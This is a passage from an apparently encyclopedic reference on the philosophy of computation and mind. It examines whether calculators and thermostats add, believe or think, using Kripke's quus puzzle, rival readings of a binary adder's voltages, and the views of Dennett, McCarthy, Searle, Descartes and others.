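In *Computationalism* (1990), the philosopher Eric Dietrich answers part of this argument. He accepts that infinitely many functions fit any finite run of a machine's inputs and outputs, but he thinks theorists are justified in choosing one when they find a procedure that explains how the machine produces its results. The procedure must be productive, which roughly means that it can go on handling new problems. His example is a pair of devices, one that multiplies by repeated addition, adding four sevens to get 4 × 7, and one that looks up the answer in a stored table.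 Dietrich says that only the first is a multiplier, because somebody had to work out the products before they could be put in the table. He would presumably also deny that a chip that stores every one-digit sum is an adder. He allows that if the two devices were alike in speed, heat and every answer, and nobody could open them, it would be reasonable to call both multipliers.

Column addition explains every answer that Goff's calculator gives, and a longer row of the same adders would go on giving sums. The clause about 100 explains none of the answers. That seems an excellent reason to prefer plus, and scientists use similar grounds to choose between laws that fit the same data. But Goff was looking for a fact in the machine that makes plus the right choice, and this reason doesn't provide one. Dietrich says openly that computational explanations, like all explanations, are relative to what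 theorists understand and find satisfactory.

Goff himself is more interested in people than in calculators. A brain is finite too, so there are numbers too large for it, and someone can define a quus that departs from plus only there. He then argues as follows:

1. If a person's mathematical thought were nothing more than the physical functioning of her brain, there would be no fact about whether she adds or quadds.
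2. There is such a fact, and she adds.
3. So her mathematical thought is more than the physical functioning of her brain.

This clearly distinguishes the diner from her calculator, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that brains do sums. A second commenter would rather reject the second premise. He thinks the function a person carries out is no more definite than the one a calculator carries out, but the person has a belief about what she is doing and the calculator has none. He seems to be right about that difference. The diner can say that she would go on in the same way however large the bill, and no state of the calculator corresponds to that thought. It is less clear that the belief solves the puzzle, because we can ask Kripke's question again about what makes it a belief about plus rather than quus.

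### The same voltages read another way

Quus differs from addition only for numbers that a calculator never reaches, but the swapped labels from the start of this reference raise a problem even for 2 + 3. Suppose that two engineers look at the same adder at the same moment, and one reads a high voltage as 1 while the other reads it as 0.

| Wires | Voltages | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
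| First number | low, high, low | 010 = 2 | 101 = 5 |
| Second number | low, high, high | 011 = 3 | 100 = 4 |
| Carry into the ones column | low | 0 | 1 |
| Output, with the last carry on the left | low, high, low, high | 0101 = 5 | 1010 = 10 |

The second engineer's sum, 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, is not a coincidence. In each column the sum digit is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are. If you swap all three inputs, an odd number of 1s becomes an even number and "at least two" becomes "at most one", so both outputs swap as well. In terms of numbers, swapping the digits turns a three-digit binary number *a* into 7 − *a*, a carry *c* into 1 − *c*, and a four-digit result *s* into 15 − *s*. And for any numbers at all,

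(7 − *a*) + (7 − *b*) + (1 − *c*) = 15 − (*a* + *b* + *c*).

So whenever the first engineer's sum is correct, the second engineer's is too. Calculators that code decimal digits one at a time allow a similar trick, in which each digit stands for nine minus itself. Under that reading, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 7 + 6 + 1 = 14.

The two engineers disagree about what the circuit computes as well as which numbers go in. Because the carry into the ones column is always low, the first says that the circuit gives the sum of the two numbers entered, and the second says that it gives one more than their sum. They also disagree about the parts, since the gate that the first calls AND is an OR gate for the second. A third engineer might read the inputs in the first way and the output in the second. She would say that the circuit subtracts the sum of its inputs from 15, so that 2 and 3 give 10.

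The printed keys and display favour the first reading because of what people take the printed shapes to mean. Dretske objected to this reliance on interpretation and wanted correlations with the world instead. The adder could instead take its inputs from automatic counters in two minibuses with seven seats each, one carrying two passengers and the other three. Its voltages would then vary with the number of passengers, without any printed labels. But they would vary just as reliably with the number of empty seats, which is five in the first minibus and four in the second.

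How the output is used can help decide between the two readings. If the output drives a machine that hands out packed lunches, and five lunches appear, the first reading gives the simplest explanation of why there is one for each passenger. The second can explain it only by subtracting everything from some other number. Wittgenstein's plain-clothes use of signs seems relevant here, since how the answer is used outside the sum fixes the reading. Dretske could still point out that the lunches matter to the passengers and not to the adder.

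### Cummins on mislabelled keys

The second engineer would not trouble Robert Cummins, because in *Interpretational Semantics* he holds that a machine adds if some interpretation matches its key presses and displays to numbers and their sums. He also thinks the machine's states represent numbers because it adds, and he considers this more important than the explanation most people would give, that it adds because its states represent numbers.

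Cummins argues that labels don't give a machine's states their meaning, and that makers can't create a meaning just by intending it. Suppose that archaeologists dig up a machine with a handle. They know from documents that it is an adding machine, but not how to enter a number or read a result, so they experiment until they find an interpretation on which its movements come out as sums. If a factory put the wrong labels on a calculator's keys and crossed the wires to its display, people would say that the labels were wrong, which Cummins thinks would make no sense if the labels determined what the states meant. Similarly, a programmer may intend a piece of data to represent an opponent's hand at bridge, but if the program plays as though the opponent held other cards, then according to Cummins the data don't represent that hand.

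This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that calculators add only because we say so, since declaring that a torch adds doesn't make it add. But the condition requires only that there be some interpretation, and both engineers have one. Cummins accepts this sort of consequence. He holds that this kind of representation is relative to a target. If one set of equations fits two different systems, he thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which of them the equations "really" represent. He also says that this kind of representation is very different from intentionality, so he can show that a calculator's states track numbers without contradicting Dretske, who denies that those states mean numbers to the calculator.

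Egan remarks that mappings of this kind are easy to come by. With no limit on interpretation, even a device that merely copies the keys you press could meet Cummins's condition for every pair of numbers. After 2 and 3 it would show "2, 3", which someone could interpret as a numeral for five, and they could interpret "4, 4" as a numeral for eight. But whoever reads the display would have to do all the sums. Cummins can separate this device from an ordinary calculator, because he distinguishes matching a function from computing it. The planets match the equations for their orbits without computing anything, while standard adding machines go through a program, in which each step causes the next. The copier goes through no steps of addition, but that rules it out only if real adding requires such steps, and Cummins's condition does not require them.

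### Dietrich on what a calculator's states are about

Dietrich goes further than Cummins and argues that computers have contents of their own. Dietrich's *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989) describes how someone would work out the design of an unfamiliar calculator. If you press 2 + 2, it just shows the last 2. If you press 2, 2 and then +, it shows 4. Pressing 1, 2, +, 3, +, 4 and + gives 10. You might guess that the calculator keeps numbers in a stack, with each new number placed on top, and that the plus key takes the top two numbers off, adds them and puts the result back. This guess explains why the operation has to come last, and why the calculator seems to lose early numbers if you enter several in a row.

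We can describe a calculator as adding only if we treat its states as standing for numbers. If its states stood for nothing, it could not even make errors. Suppose a telephone receiver gave out "goodbye" every time the signal for "hello" arrived. Its physical behaviour would be perfectly regular, and only someone who interpreted the signals could tell that anything was wrong.

Searle could accept all of this and say that it proves his point, since people bring in the contents because they need them for their explanations. Dietrich says that people who found a calculator in the desert and had no concept of addition would form a quite different theory of it. He thinks this dependence on the explainer does no harm, because it occurs in every science. Even astronomers could put the earth at the centre if they had some reason to. In his view, the best explanation of the calculator is still as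 good as an explanation can be. Searle thinks the dependence matters more, because a heart pumps whatever anyone's purposes are, while a calculator's adding depends on those purposes.

His second argument, about programs with variables, is meant to work even if nobody is there to explain anything. To carry out an instruction to add 1 to *x*, a computer has to look up what *x* currently stands for, such as "6". So *x* has a meaning for the computer, and what the computer does next depends on that meaning. The memory key on many pocket calculators works similarly. It recalls whatever number the user stored, so it can stand for 6 at one time and 40 at another, and the calculator uses that number.

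Dietrich believes this undermines Dretske's claim that computers can't add, which he takes to rest on the idea that computers handle symbols without regard to what they stand for. He is right that the memory key stands for something inside the machine. But as he says himself, *x* stands for the expression "6" in the machine, whereas for us it stands for the number six. The two engineers can agree that the memory key stands for the pattern of voltages in a certain register, but they will still disagree about which number that pattern stands for.

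### Causes and might-have-beens

In another reply, the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that computation needs a mapping but argues that a physical system carries out a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the structure of the computation. Each part of the computation's state has to correspond to a separate part of the system, and those parts have to affect one another as the computation requires. This has to hold for inputs the system never receives as well as for those it does.

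Searle's wall fails this test. Someone who recorded the movements of its molecules for a second could afterwards pair them with the steps by which an adder gets from 2 and 3 to 5. But a three-column adder accepts 64 different pairs of numbers, and it would have given 6 if someone had entered 4 instead of 3. The wall has nowhere to enter a 4, and no change to it would have produced the right steps for the other 63 pairs. The wall also fails Cummins's test, which includes what would normally happen if someone pressed other keys.

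Searle said in advance that restrictions of this kind would not help, because someone still has to assign a computational role to the physical states. That is true, but less follows from it than he thinks. People can choose to measure a plank in feet or metres, but their choice doesn't change its length. Similarly, once someone has chosen to read high voltages as 1, the circuit determines whether the results are right for all 64 pairs. A calculator has a causal structure that nearly everything else lacks, and it would still have that structure if every person disappeared.

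However, the circuit's structure does not determine which of the two engineers' readings is correct. On one reading it adds the two numbers, and on the other, which swaps the digits 0 and 1, it adds them and one more. Both readings fit all 64 pairs of inputs, including any that are never entered. The circuit also takes no input above 7, so its structure can't distinguish plus from a version of quus that differs from plus only when a number is 8 or more.

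A theorist could relabel nerve cells in the same way, reading a firing cell as 0 and a silent one as 1. If relabelling shows that a calculator doesn't add, it should also show that a brain considered on its own doesn't. But the diner plainly adds, so something more than the pattern of firing in her head must make her sum a sum about money. It might be that she then puts the right notes on the table, or that there is something it is like for her to work it out.

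## Whether a simple machine can be said to have beliefs

Searle and Dretske looked for something that would make a machine's states mean numbers, and neither found it in a calculator. A different approach is to ask when it is right to use mental words for a machine. People often say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a phone thinks it is still in Madrid. Much of this is obviously figurative, but some philosophers and computer scientists argue that part of it is literally true, even of a thermostat.

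### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, describes a simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy says this thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also says it has one goal, that the room should be OK.

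McCarthy says the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He also sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

McCarthy considers it legitimate to say that a machine has beliefs when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers it useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he defends ascribing beliefs to one partly to provoke people who think all such talk is sloppy.

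He proposes several criteria for deciding which beliefs a machine has. Its beliefs should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, change sensibly as new information arrives and be as consistent as possible. The machine's actions should make sense as a way of reaching its goals. If two sets of beliefs explain the same behaviour, the smaller set is better. This last rule keeps us from attributing beliefs to stones, since beliefs would not help to explain anything a stone does.

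McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to a machine to solving a cryptogram. You can't prove that your solution is the only one, but you almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message because it is so simple that more than one set of beliefs can fit it. McCarthy mentions a second set, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which set is better. A calculator's adder has the same problem, since the two engineers who read its voltages in opposite ways have each found a solution that fits.

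McCarthy argues that an engineer may need to talk about a machine's beliefs even if she has its complete program, because she usually can't see what state the machine is in, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. He gives the example of a large computer that divides its time among many users and isn't running one man's program. A technician could guess that the computer believes the man has just had his turn, or that he has used up his quota, and could test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works.

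McCarthy also had a more ordinary example from his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and a plumber found that a valve had stuck. Thinking about the thermostats' beliefs gave McCarthy two sensible possibilities to rule out, although it didn't find the fault.

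### What a calculator might believe

It is sometimes useful to describe a calculator as having beliefs. On many basic calculators, pressing 2 + 3 × 4 = gives 20, although the usual order of operations gives 14. Someone might explain to a puzzled user that the calculator thinks she has finished adding when she presses the multiplication key. This tells her that the machine carries out the waiting addition as soon as she presses another operation key.

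It is less clear that the explanation passes McCarthy's test of legitimacy. If we say that a waiter thinks a customer has finished ordering, we expect him to walk off to the kitchen, but also to stop if she calls him back, to apologise, and perhaps to wait longer next time. Only the first of these has a counterpart in the calculator, so saying that it thinks its user has finished gives much less information about the machine than the same statement gives about the waiter. McCarthy refuses in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. But this objection concerns a single quality, belief, and how little we learn by ascribing it to the calculator.

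McCarthy also distinguished believing the laws of logic from merely using them. Many programs of his time could infer "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*", but he denied that they believed the rule, because they could not represent sentences about sentences. By the same reasoning, a calculator uses the rule for carrying without believing it. Rapaport similarly denied that Cal has a theory of arithmetic.

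### Three ways of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines belief by means of prediction. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances:

- In the physical stance, you find out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, and work out from the laws of physics what will happen.
- In the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its design requires. This is how nearly everyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring.
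- In the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

Dennett holds that a thing really has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour from the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, there is nothing more to having beliefs.

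Each strategy can be applied to three cases in which someone enters 2 + 3 on a calculator that uses the three-column binary adder described at the start of this reference. In the first case, the calculator works normally. In the second, the wire that takes the carry from the twos column to the fours column has broken, so the fours column always receives a carry of 0. The adder then produces 001 instead of 101, and the display shows 1. In the third, the battery is flat.

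| Condition | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 5, after tracing the voltages | 5, because showing sums is what it is for | 5, because it wants to show the right answer and knows what that is |
| Broken carry wire | 1, after tracing the voltages | 5, which is wrong; 1 if the description includes the break | 5, which is wrong; 1 if we give it a suitable false belief |
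| Flat battery | Blank | 5, which is wrong; blank if the description includes the power supply | 5, which is wrong |

When a machine fails to behave as designed, Dennett recommends going back to physics, as you would have to for an alarm clock full of liquid helium. McCarthy objects in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that many faults don't require this. If you notice that an alarm clock runs slow, you can still predict when it will ring, even if you don't know whether it has gears or transistors. The broken wire supports his objection. Every sum that needs the missing carry comes out exactly four too low and every other sum comes out right, so someone who knows this can predict all the broken calculator's answers without knowing anything about transistors. The flat battery doesn't require much physics either, although you might need it to predict what a calculator with a nearly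 flat battery will do.

McCarthy thinks we can often predict human errors from false beliefs. We could try this with the broken calculator by saying it believes that carries into the fours column don't count. A pupil who never carries would write that 27 + 35 = 52. If we say she believes you can leave out the carried digit, we expect her to make the same mistake on the blackboard, to defend it if challenged, and to be puzzled when she puts 27 marbles with 35 and counts 62. If we say the calculator has a false belief, we expect only wrong answers to certain sums. We also had to discover the pattern of wrong answers, or the broken wire, before we knew which false belief to attribute to it.

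### Whether the intentional stance adds anything

For a working calculator, the intentional stance usually gives the same predictions as the design stance, and sometimes worse ones. On many eight-digit calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999, but an agent that understood fractions and wanted to give correct answers would say 1. Dennett allows us to start from perfect rationality and then lower our expectations, but to know how far to lower them here, we would have to find out how many digits the machine keeps, which is a fact about its design.

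Hardly anyone could work out a chess computer's next move from its program, yet a decent player can often see that it won't take her knight because it would lose a rook a few moves later. She predicts this by assuming that the computer wants to win and has noticed the danger. A calculator's user never needs to make such assumptions, because showing the answer is both what the calculator should do and what it is designed to do.

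Dennett worries that his definition might apply to everything. He points out that we could treat a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and could then correctly predict that it won't move. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. A calculator is somewhat different, because a child who doesn't know what it is for could learn that it "tells you the answer" and then make thousands of correct predictions that she couldn't have made before.

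Nearly every adult knows what a calculator is for, and so gains nothing from the intentional stance. This is a difficulty for Dennett, who doesn't want a thing to have beliefs for one observer and lack them for a cleverer one. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would understand us as fully as an engineer understands a thermostat, but he says they would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see us as having beliefs. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, all with much the same effect on the market. To see what these movements have in common, the Martians would have to see that he wants to buy shares.

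Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations to ones that mention beliefs, since the principles of chemistry are broader and deeper and can be more precise. Dennett's stockbroker example suggests that we shouldn't, because the chemist would miss what all the orders have in common.

We can use the same test on the calculator. Machines made of brass wheels, relays or silicon chips all show 5 after someone enters 2 + 3, and a Martian who followed only the particles would miss this pattern. But he could describe it with arithmetic alone, without supposing that any of the machines wanted to give the right answer or believed that it was 5. If Dennett's argument depends on patterns that we can describe only in terms of belief and desire, it gives us no good reason to say that a calculator has either.

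McCarthy would attribute beliefs to machines more readily than Dennett. In his comments on Dennett, he suggests that the intentional stance may just be one kind of design stance, and he doubts that anything with beliefs must also have goals. He thinks Dennett asks for unnecessarily complete sets of beliefs and desires in order to convince sceptics. On McCarthy's view, a state of a calculator could count as a belief about which key someone pressed, even if the calculator had no goals.

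### Searle's hunk of metal

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which introduced the Chinese room, Searle (1980) argues that we speak metaphorically when we say that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not divide. He says that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they shared our understanding. He also says that he understands English fully, French less well and German less well still, but that the adding machine's understanding is "zero".

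Searle singles out McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He wanted a science of the mind to explain how people differ from thermostats and livers. He argues that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs just as we do, then minds are everywhere and the theory can't explain that difference. He declines to argue that thermostats lack beliefs because, for him, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have them and thermostats and adding machines don't. He therefore considers any theory that implies otherwise false.

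Searle argues that a person's beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious, dogmatic or superstitious, and that nothing about a thermostat corresponds to any of these. This is a fair description of the difference, but it doesn't show where to draw the line between things that have beliefs and things that don't. A dog's belief that there is food in the bowl is presumably not superstitious, yet Searle accepts that dogs have mental states.

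McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him, and that he had never meant that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way for someone to describe it, as is sometimes the case with thermostats. For example, you might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child understands at once because she knows plenty about fooling people, even though she knows nothing about thermostats.

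This shows that the description is useful to the child, which Searle never denied. He could call it a good metaphor. McCarthy also answers that a theory of belief has to cover simple cases as well as interesting ones, just as the number system includes 0 and 1 even though nobody would need numbers if there were never more than one thing to count. But a box with zero apples has no apples in it, so if a thermostat is like 0, it has no beliefs, and Searle can accept the comparison. In his comments on Dennett, McCarthy puts the thermostat at 1 or perhaps 2, but that assumes the thermostat has beliefs, which Searle disputes.

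Searle is less convincing when he says that a theory can't explain what is special about people if it attributes beliefs to thermostats. Ice and steam both contain thermal energy, and physicists could explain how they differ without denying that ice has any. Likewise, a theory on which thermostats have three beliefs and people have millions could explain much about the difference between them, as long as it explained what the extra beliefs depend on.

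In *True Believers*, Dennett credits a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, then admits that this is too generous, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train equally well. He then imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to anything except the heating of a room, so its states become more definitely about that room. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" in this series at which real representation begins.

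Dennett's account works better for boilers than for numbers. An adder can add up passengers, votes or bricks without any change, and on his account that gives its states very little meaning. But the diner's thought that two and three make five applies just as widely, and that does not make it less meaningful. Unlike the calculator, the diner can recognise all these different things as cases for adding.

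Searle would reject the series altogether. He imagines a robot with a camera and mechanical arms, and a man inside it who does the computer's work by hand. The man matches symbols without knowing that some of them come from the camera and others move the arms. Searle concludes that the camera and arms add nothing to what the man or the robot understands. He says we would naturally credit such a robot with a mind if we saw only its behaviour, but would stop once we knew how its program produced that behaviour.

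For Dennett, explaining how behaviour came about doesn't make the pattern in it disappear. Otherwise, Martians who could explain our behaviour would be right to deny that we have beliefs. Searle can answer that brains are a special case because they cause mental states and programs alone don't. They disagree about whether belief is the pattern or something that causes it. Their views on the thermostat are much closer than they sound, since Dennett calls its beliefs "degenerate" and Searle denies that it has any.

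### Whether arithmetic by machine is a cognitive function

A calculator might perform a cognitive function without having beliefs, as a person's brain does when it adjusts for the angle of a page she is reading. Rapaport counted calculating as a mental ability, which was enough for what he called minimal thinking. Others have proposed a mark of the cognitive, a feature that separates processes such as remembering and inferring from those such as digestion.

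The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve states with non-derived content, which are states that are about something without anyone having assigned them a meaning. A calculator on its own does not meet this requirement if its numerals get their meaning from its makers and users. For the same reason, Adams and Aizawa don't think that a person's use of a tool makes what happens inside the tool cognitive. They joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it. Dennett, however, denies that anyone has non-derived content, since he thinks that evolution gave our states their meaning much as engineers give meaning to the states of a machine. If he is right, the requirement excludes people as well as calculators.

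Another possible mark of cognition is flexible control of behaviour, where a process counts as cognitive if it lets a system adapt what it does to changing conditions. A thermostat meets this standard slightly better than a calculator, because it changes the room's temperature and then responds to the change. A calculator's only behaviour is its display, and what the display shows has no effect on it. But when a shopper adds up her prices on a calculator, sees that the total is £23 and puts the cheese back, she is adapting her behaviour, and the calculator's addition is part of how she does it.

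The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that a process is cognitive if it belongs to a cognitive system, a lasting and integrated set of mechanisms that work together on many different tasks. This definition isn't circular, because Rupert identifies the system by how its parts work together. Memory, sight and attention, for example, combine in different ways when a person cooks, drives or talks. A calculator by itself belongs to no such system. One that a shopper borrows for a minute hardly becomes part of her cognitive system, and even one that she always carries helps her only with arithmetic.

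In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside the head is part of a person's cognitive process if it does a job that we would call cognitive inside the head. They described a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries, and compared the notebook to another person's memory. They also thought a calculator could be connected to its user reliably enough to count if it was always there when she needed it.

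Their rule seems to support counting a calculator's work as cognitive while someone is using it, since a person who multiplied 387 by 46 in her head would certainly be doing something cognitive. But it doesn't follow that the calculator does anything cognitive when it lies in a drawer, or even when a cat walks across its keys. On their view, the process belongs to the person and the calculator together. The distinction matters because the two together can do something the calculator can't. If a shopper types an extra zero and her lunch comes to £90, she sees that the total can't be right and enters the prices again, while the calculator alone would go on displaying £90.

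None of these proposals makes a calculator's arithmetic cognitive when nobody is using it. Anyone who thinks it is cognitive even then has to argue, as Hauser does, that the procedure itself is enough. Whether the arithmetic becomes cognitive when someone uses the machine depends on which proposal is right. Control of behaviour and Clark and Chalmers's rule suggest that it does, while Rupert would deny it, as would Adams and Aizawa.

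### What people say

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should look at how people use the word "think" before asking whether a machine could do it. In section 359 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and wonders whether we should call the human body such a machine. In section 360 he considers the objection that a machine surely can't think, and says that this isn't an empirical statement. He observes that we say only that human beings and things like them think, though we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. He advises us to look at the word as a tool.

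Wittgenstein had made the same point earlier in the *Blue Book*. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes his remark that "A machine thinks" seems nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. On this view, building a better machine wouldn't solve the problem. But Nyiri also cites a 1931 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein says he can imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a person in pain, and sees no difficulty in calling another person's body a machine that has pains. So he wasn't saying that no machine could ever think. Whether one could depends on how much it resembles a living person, and a pocket calculator resembles one only when it gives the answer to a sum.

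In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss. But he predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He was thinking of machines that could hold a conversation, and didn't suggest that people would say the same of the mechanical calculators already common in offices.

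If people do come to talk as Turing predicted, it could be because they learned something new about machines or because they widened the meaning of "thinking". People say that a ferry sails at noon although it has no sails, and this use of the word didn't require any discovery about ferries. Similarly, someone who says that a slow computer is thinking may mean only that it is busy.

In a 2010 study, the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested how people talk about a simple robot. The robot had a video camera and arms, and it moved a red box when told to. Most people without philosophical training were willing to say that it saw red. When the robot received an electric shock instead, they tended to deny that it felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny both.

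This is good evidence that people don't treat all mental words alike. It is weaker evidence that they think the robot has a visual experience, because "it saw red" may just mean that it could tell the red box from the others. "The calculator adds" is ambiguous in the same way. Most people will agree with it, but you can't tell from their agreement whether they mean that the machine does what a person does when she adds, or only that it shows the right answer.

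A better survey could ask follow-up questions to find out what people mean, and so settle whether "adds" and "believes", as most speakers use them, apply to calculators. Sometimes the speakers could still be wrong. People called whales fish for centuries, and a survey could not have revealed the mistake, because it was about whales. But weekends have no hidden nature for scientists to discover, so once we know how people use the word "weekend", there is nothing more to find out about what counts as one.

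Dennett and Searle disagree about what kind of word "belief" is. For Searle, it names a biological state caused by the brain, so people could be wrong about which things have it, as they were when they thought whales were fish. Dennett thinks anyone can find out whether something has beliefs by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and seeing how well this predicts its behavior. Either philosopher could accept any finding about whether people say calculators have beliefs.

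## Whether there can be thinking without self-awareness

Someone can apply Dennett's test for belief to a machine without knowing whether the machine is aware of anything. Many people would say that this misses the point, because a calculator can't be thinking if it has no idea that it is thinking. That objection could mean any of three things:

- To think, a thing must be aware of itself as a thinker.
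- To have a particular thought, a thing must be aware of that thought.
- To think, a thing must have some experience, even if it experiences only smells and sounds.

A person or animal can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A driver deep in conversation may brake for a red light and not know afterwards that she did. She knows that she is a person with thoughts, but she may not have been aware of the thought that the light was red. A dog that sees a ball roll under a sofa and runs round to the other side seems to think that the ball will come out there. It probably has no notion of itself as a thing with thoughts, yet hardly anyone doubts that it sees the ball.

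| | Aware of itself as a thinker | Aware of the particular thought | Has some experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman checking her own sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver braking while she talks | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Dog waiting for a ball | Probably not | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| Calculator adding 2 and 3 | No | No | Apparently not |

If thinking requires awareness of oneself as a thinker, then apparently neither a dog nor a calculator can think. If it requires only some experience, a dog can think, but a calculator apparently can't.

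David Chalmers defends this description of the dog in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. He thinks a dog might have visual experiences but lack the concepts needed to monitor them. Similarly, people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience. He also denies that a creature must be able to report an experience to have one, because dogs and cats can't report anything.

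The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for the strictest requirement, that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief. If a man believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must notice that what he believed was false, which is a belief about a belief. But when a dog expects a ball to come out and it doesn't, the dog looks somewhere else. The dog has apparently corrected its belief about the ball, and it is hard to see why it would need the concept of a belief to do that.

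### Descartes's definition

In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes defined thought as everything that happens in us in such a way that we are aware of it. He included seeing and feeling as well as reasoning. In his example, a man says "I am walking, so I exist." The man could be wrong about the walking, since he might be asleep in bed, but he can't be wrong that he seems to himself to be walking, and only this seeming counts as a thought.

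Descartes defined thought as what we are aware of happening within us, which makes an unconscious thought a contradiction. He had a good reason for this, because he was looking for something he could not doubt, and he could hardly use a thought he knew nothing about. But someone who wants to know what goes on in minds has a different purpose. A process that worked just like conscious reasoning, except that nobody was aware of it, would not count as thought under Descartes's definition, but we would still have to find out whether such processes exist.

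Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read the *Meditations* before publication, objected that a mind may contain much that it is unaware of, and gave the example of an infant in the womb. Descartes replied that the infant is aware of its thoughts but doesn't remember them later. The problem with this reply is that it is hard to refute. The driver's friend could likewise say that she was aware of the red light but forgot it at once, and no later question to her could show otherwise.

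Descartes did not require a thinker to reflect on itself. When another critic, Pierre Bourdin, claimed that a mind must also think that it is thinking, Descartes compared this to saying that nobody is an architect until he has reflected on his own skill. For Descartes, the awareness that makes something a thought is part of the thought itself.

### Searle's connection principle

Most of what people believe is not in their minds at any given moment. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Searle therefore rejects Descartes's requirement and puts a weaker one in its place, which he calls the connection principle. It allows unconscious mental states, but only if they are states of a kind that could become conscious. His argument, first published in 1990, goes roughly like this:

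1. Every thought presents its object in a particular way. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry wants water but doesn't want H₂O, although they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about behaviour or nerve cells can't fully settle which way that is, since whatever the man does to get water he also does to get H₂O.
3. While a thought is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about nerve cells and what they can cause.
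4. So an unconscious state can be a thought about water only because it could cause a conscious thought about water.

The sleeping man's belief passes the test because he would express it if someone woke him and asked. The growth of the fatty sheath around his nerve fibres fails, as does every state of a calculator, because neither could ever become conscious in the way a belief can.

The second step is open to doubt, because wanting water and wanting H₂O can lead people to act differently. The thirsty man may well leave a bottle labelled "H₂O" alone, while a chemist would drink it. Searle could answer that behaviour never rules out every alternative, just as a calculator's answers never ruled out quus, but this would help him only if consciousness does rule them out.

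The meaning of "could" is also a problem. Searle accepts that a thought may be blocked from consciousness by brain damage and still be a thought. But someone might say that the early stages of vision are also blocked, by the brain's normal wiring. He needs a reason to count the damaged case and exclude the normal one, and the reason can't just be that only the damaged case involves thoughts.

### What it is like to think something

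Some philosophers connect thought and experience more closely. Galen Strawson imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listening to the same news broadcast in French. They hear much the same sounds, but their experiences differ greatly, because only the Frenchman has the experience of understanding. Strawson concludes that experience includes more than sensations and images. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that this kind of experience gives thoughts their basic content. On their view, a thought is about the numbers two and three because of what it is like to think it.

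If they are right, a system without experience has no thoughts of its own. Their view would also explain how the diner can mean plus when no fact about her calculator determines whether it computes plus or quus. But Kripke considered and rejected this explanation when he devised the puzzle. Even if meaning plus had its own feeling, as a headache does, the diner couldn't tell from that feeling how to answer a sum she had never done before.

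Strawson's example shows that understanding makes a difference to experience, but it doesn't show which depends on the other. The Frenchman may have the experience because he has understood the sentence, in which case he might have understood it without having the experience.

### Leibniz and the sound of the sea

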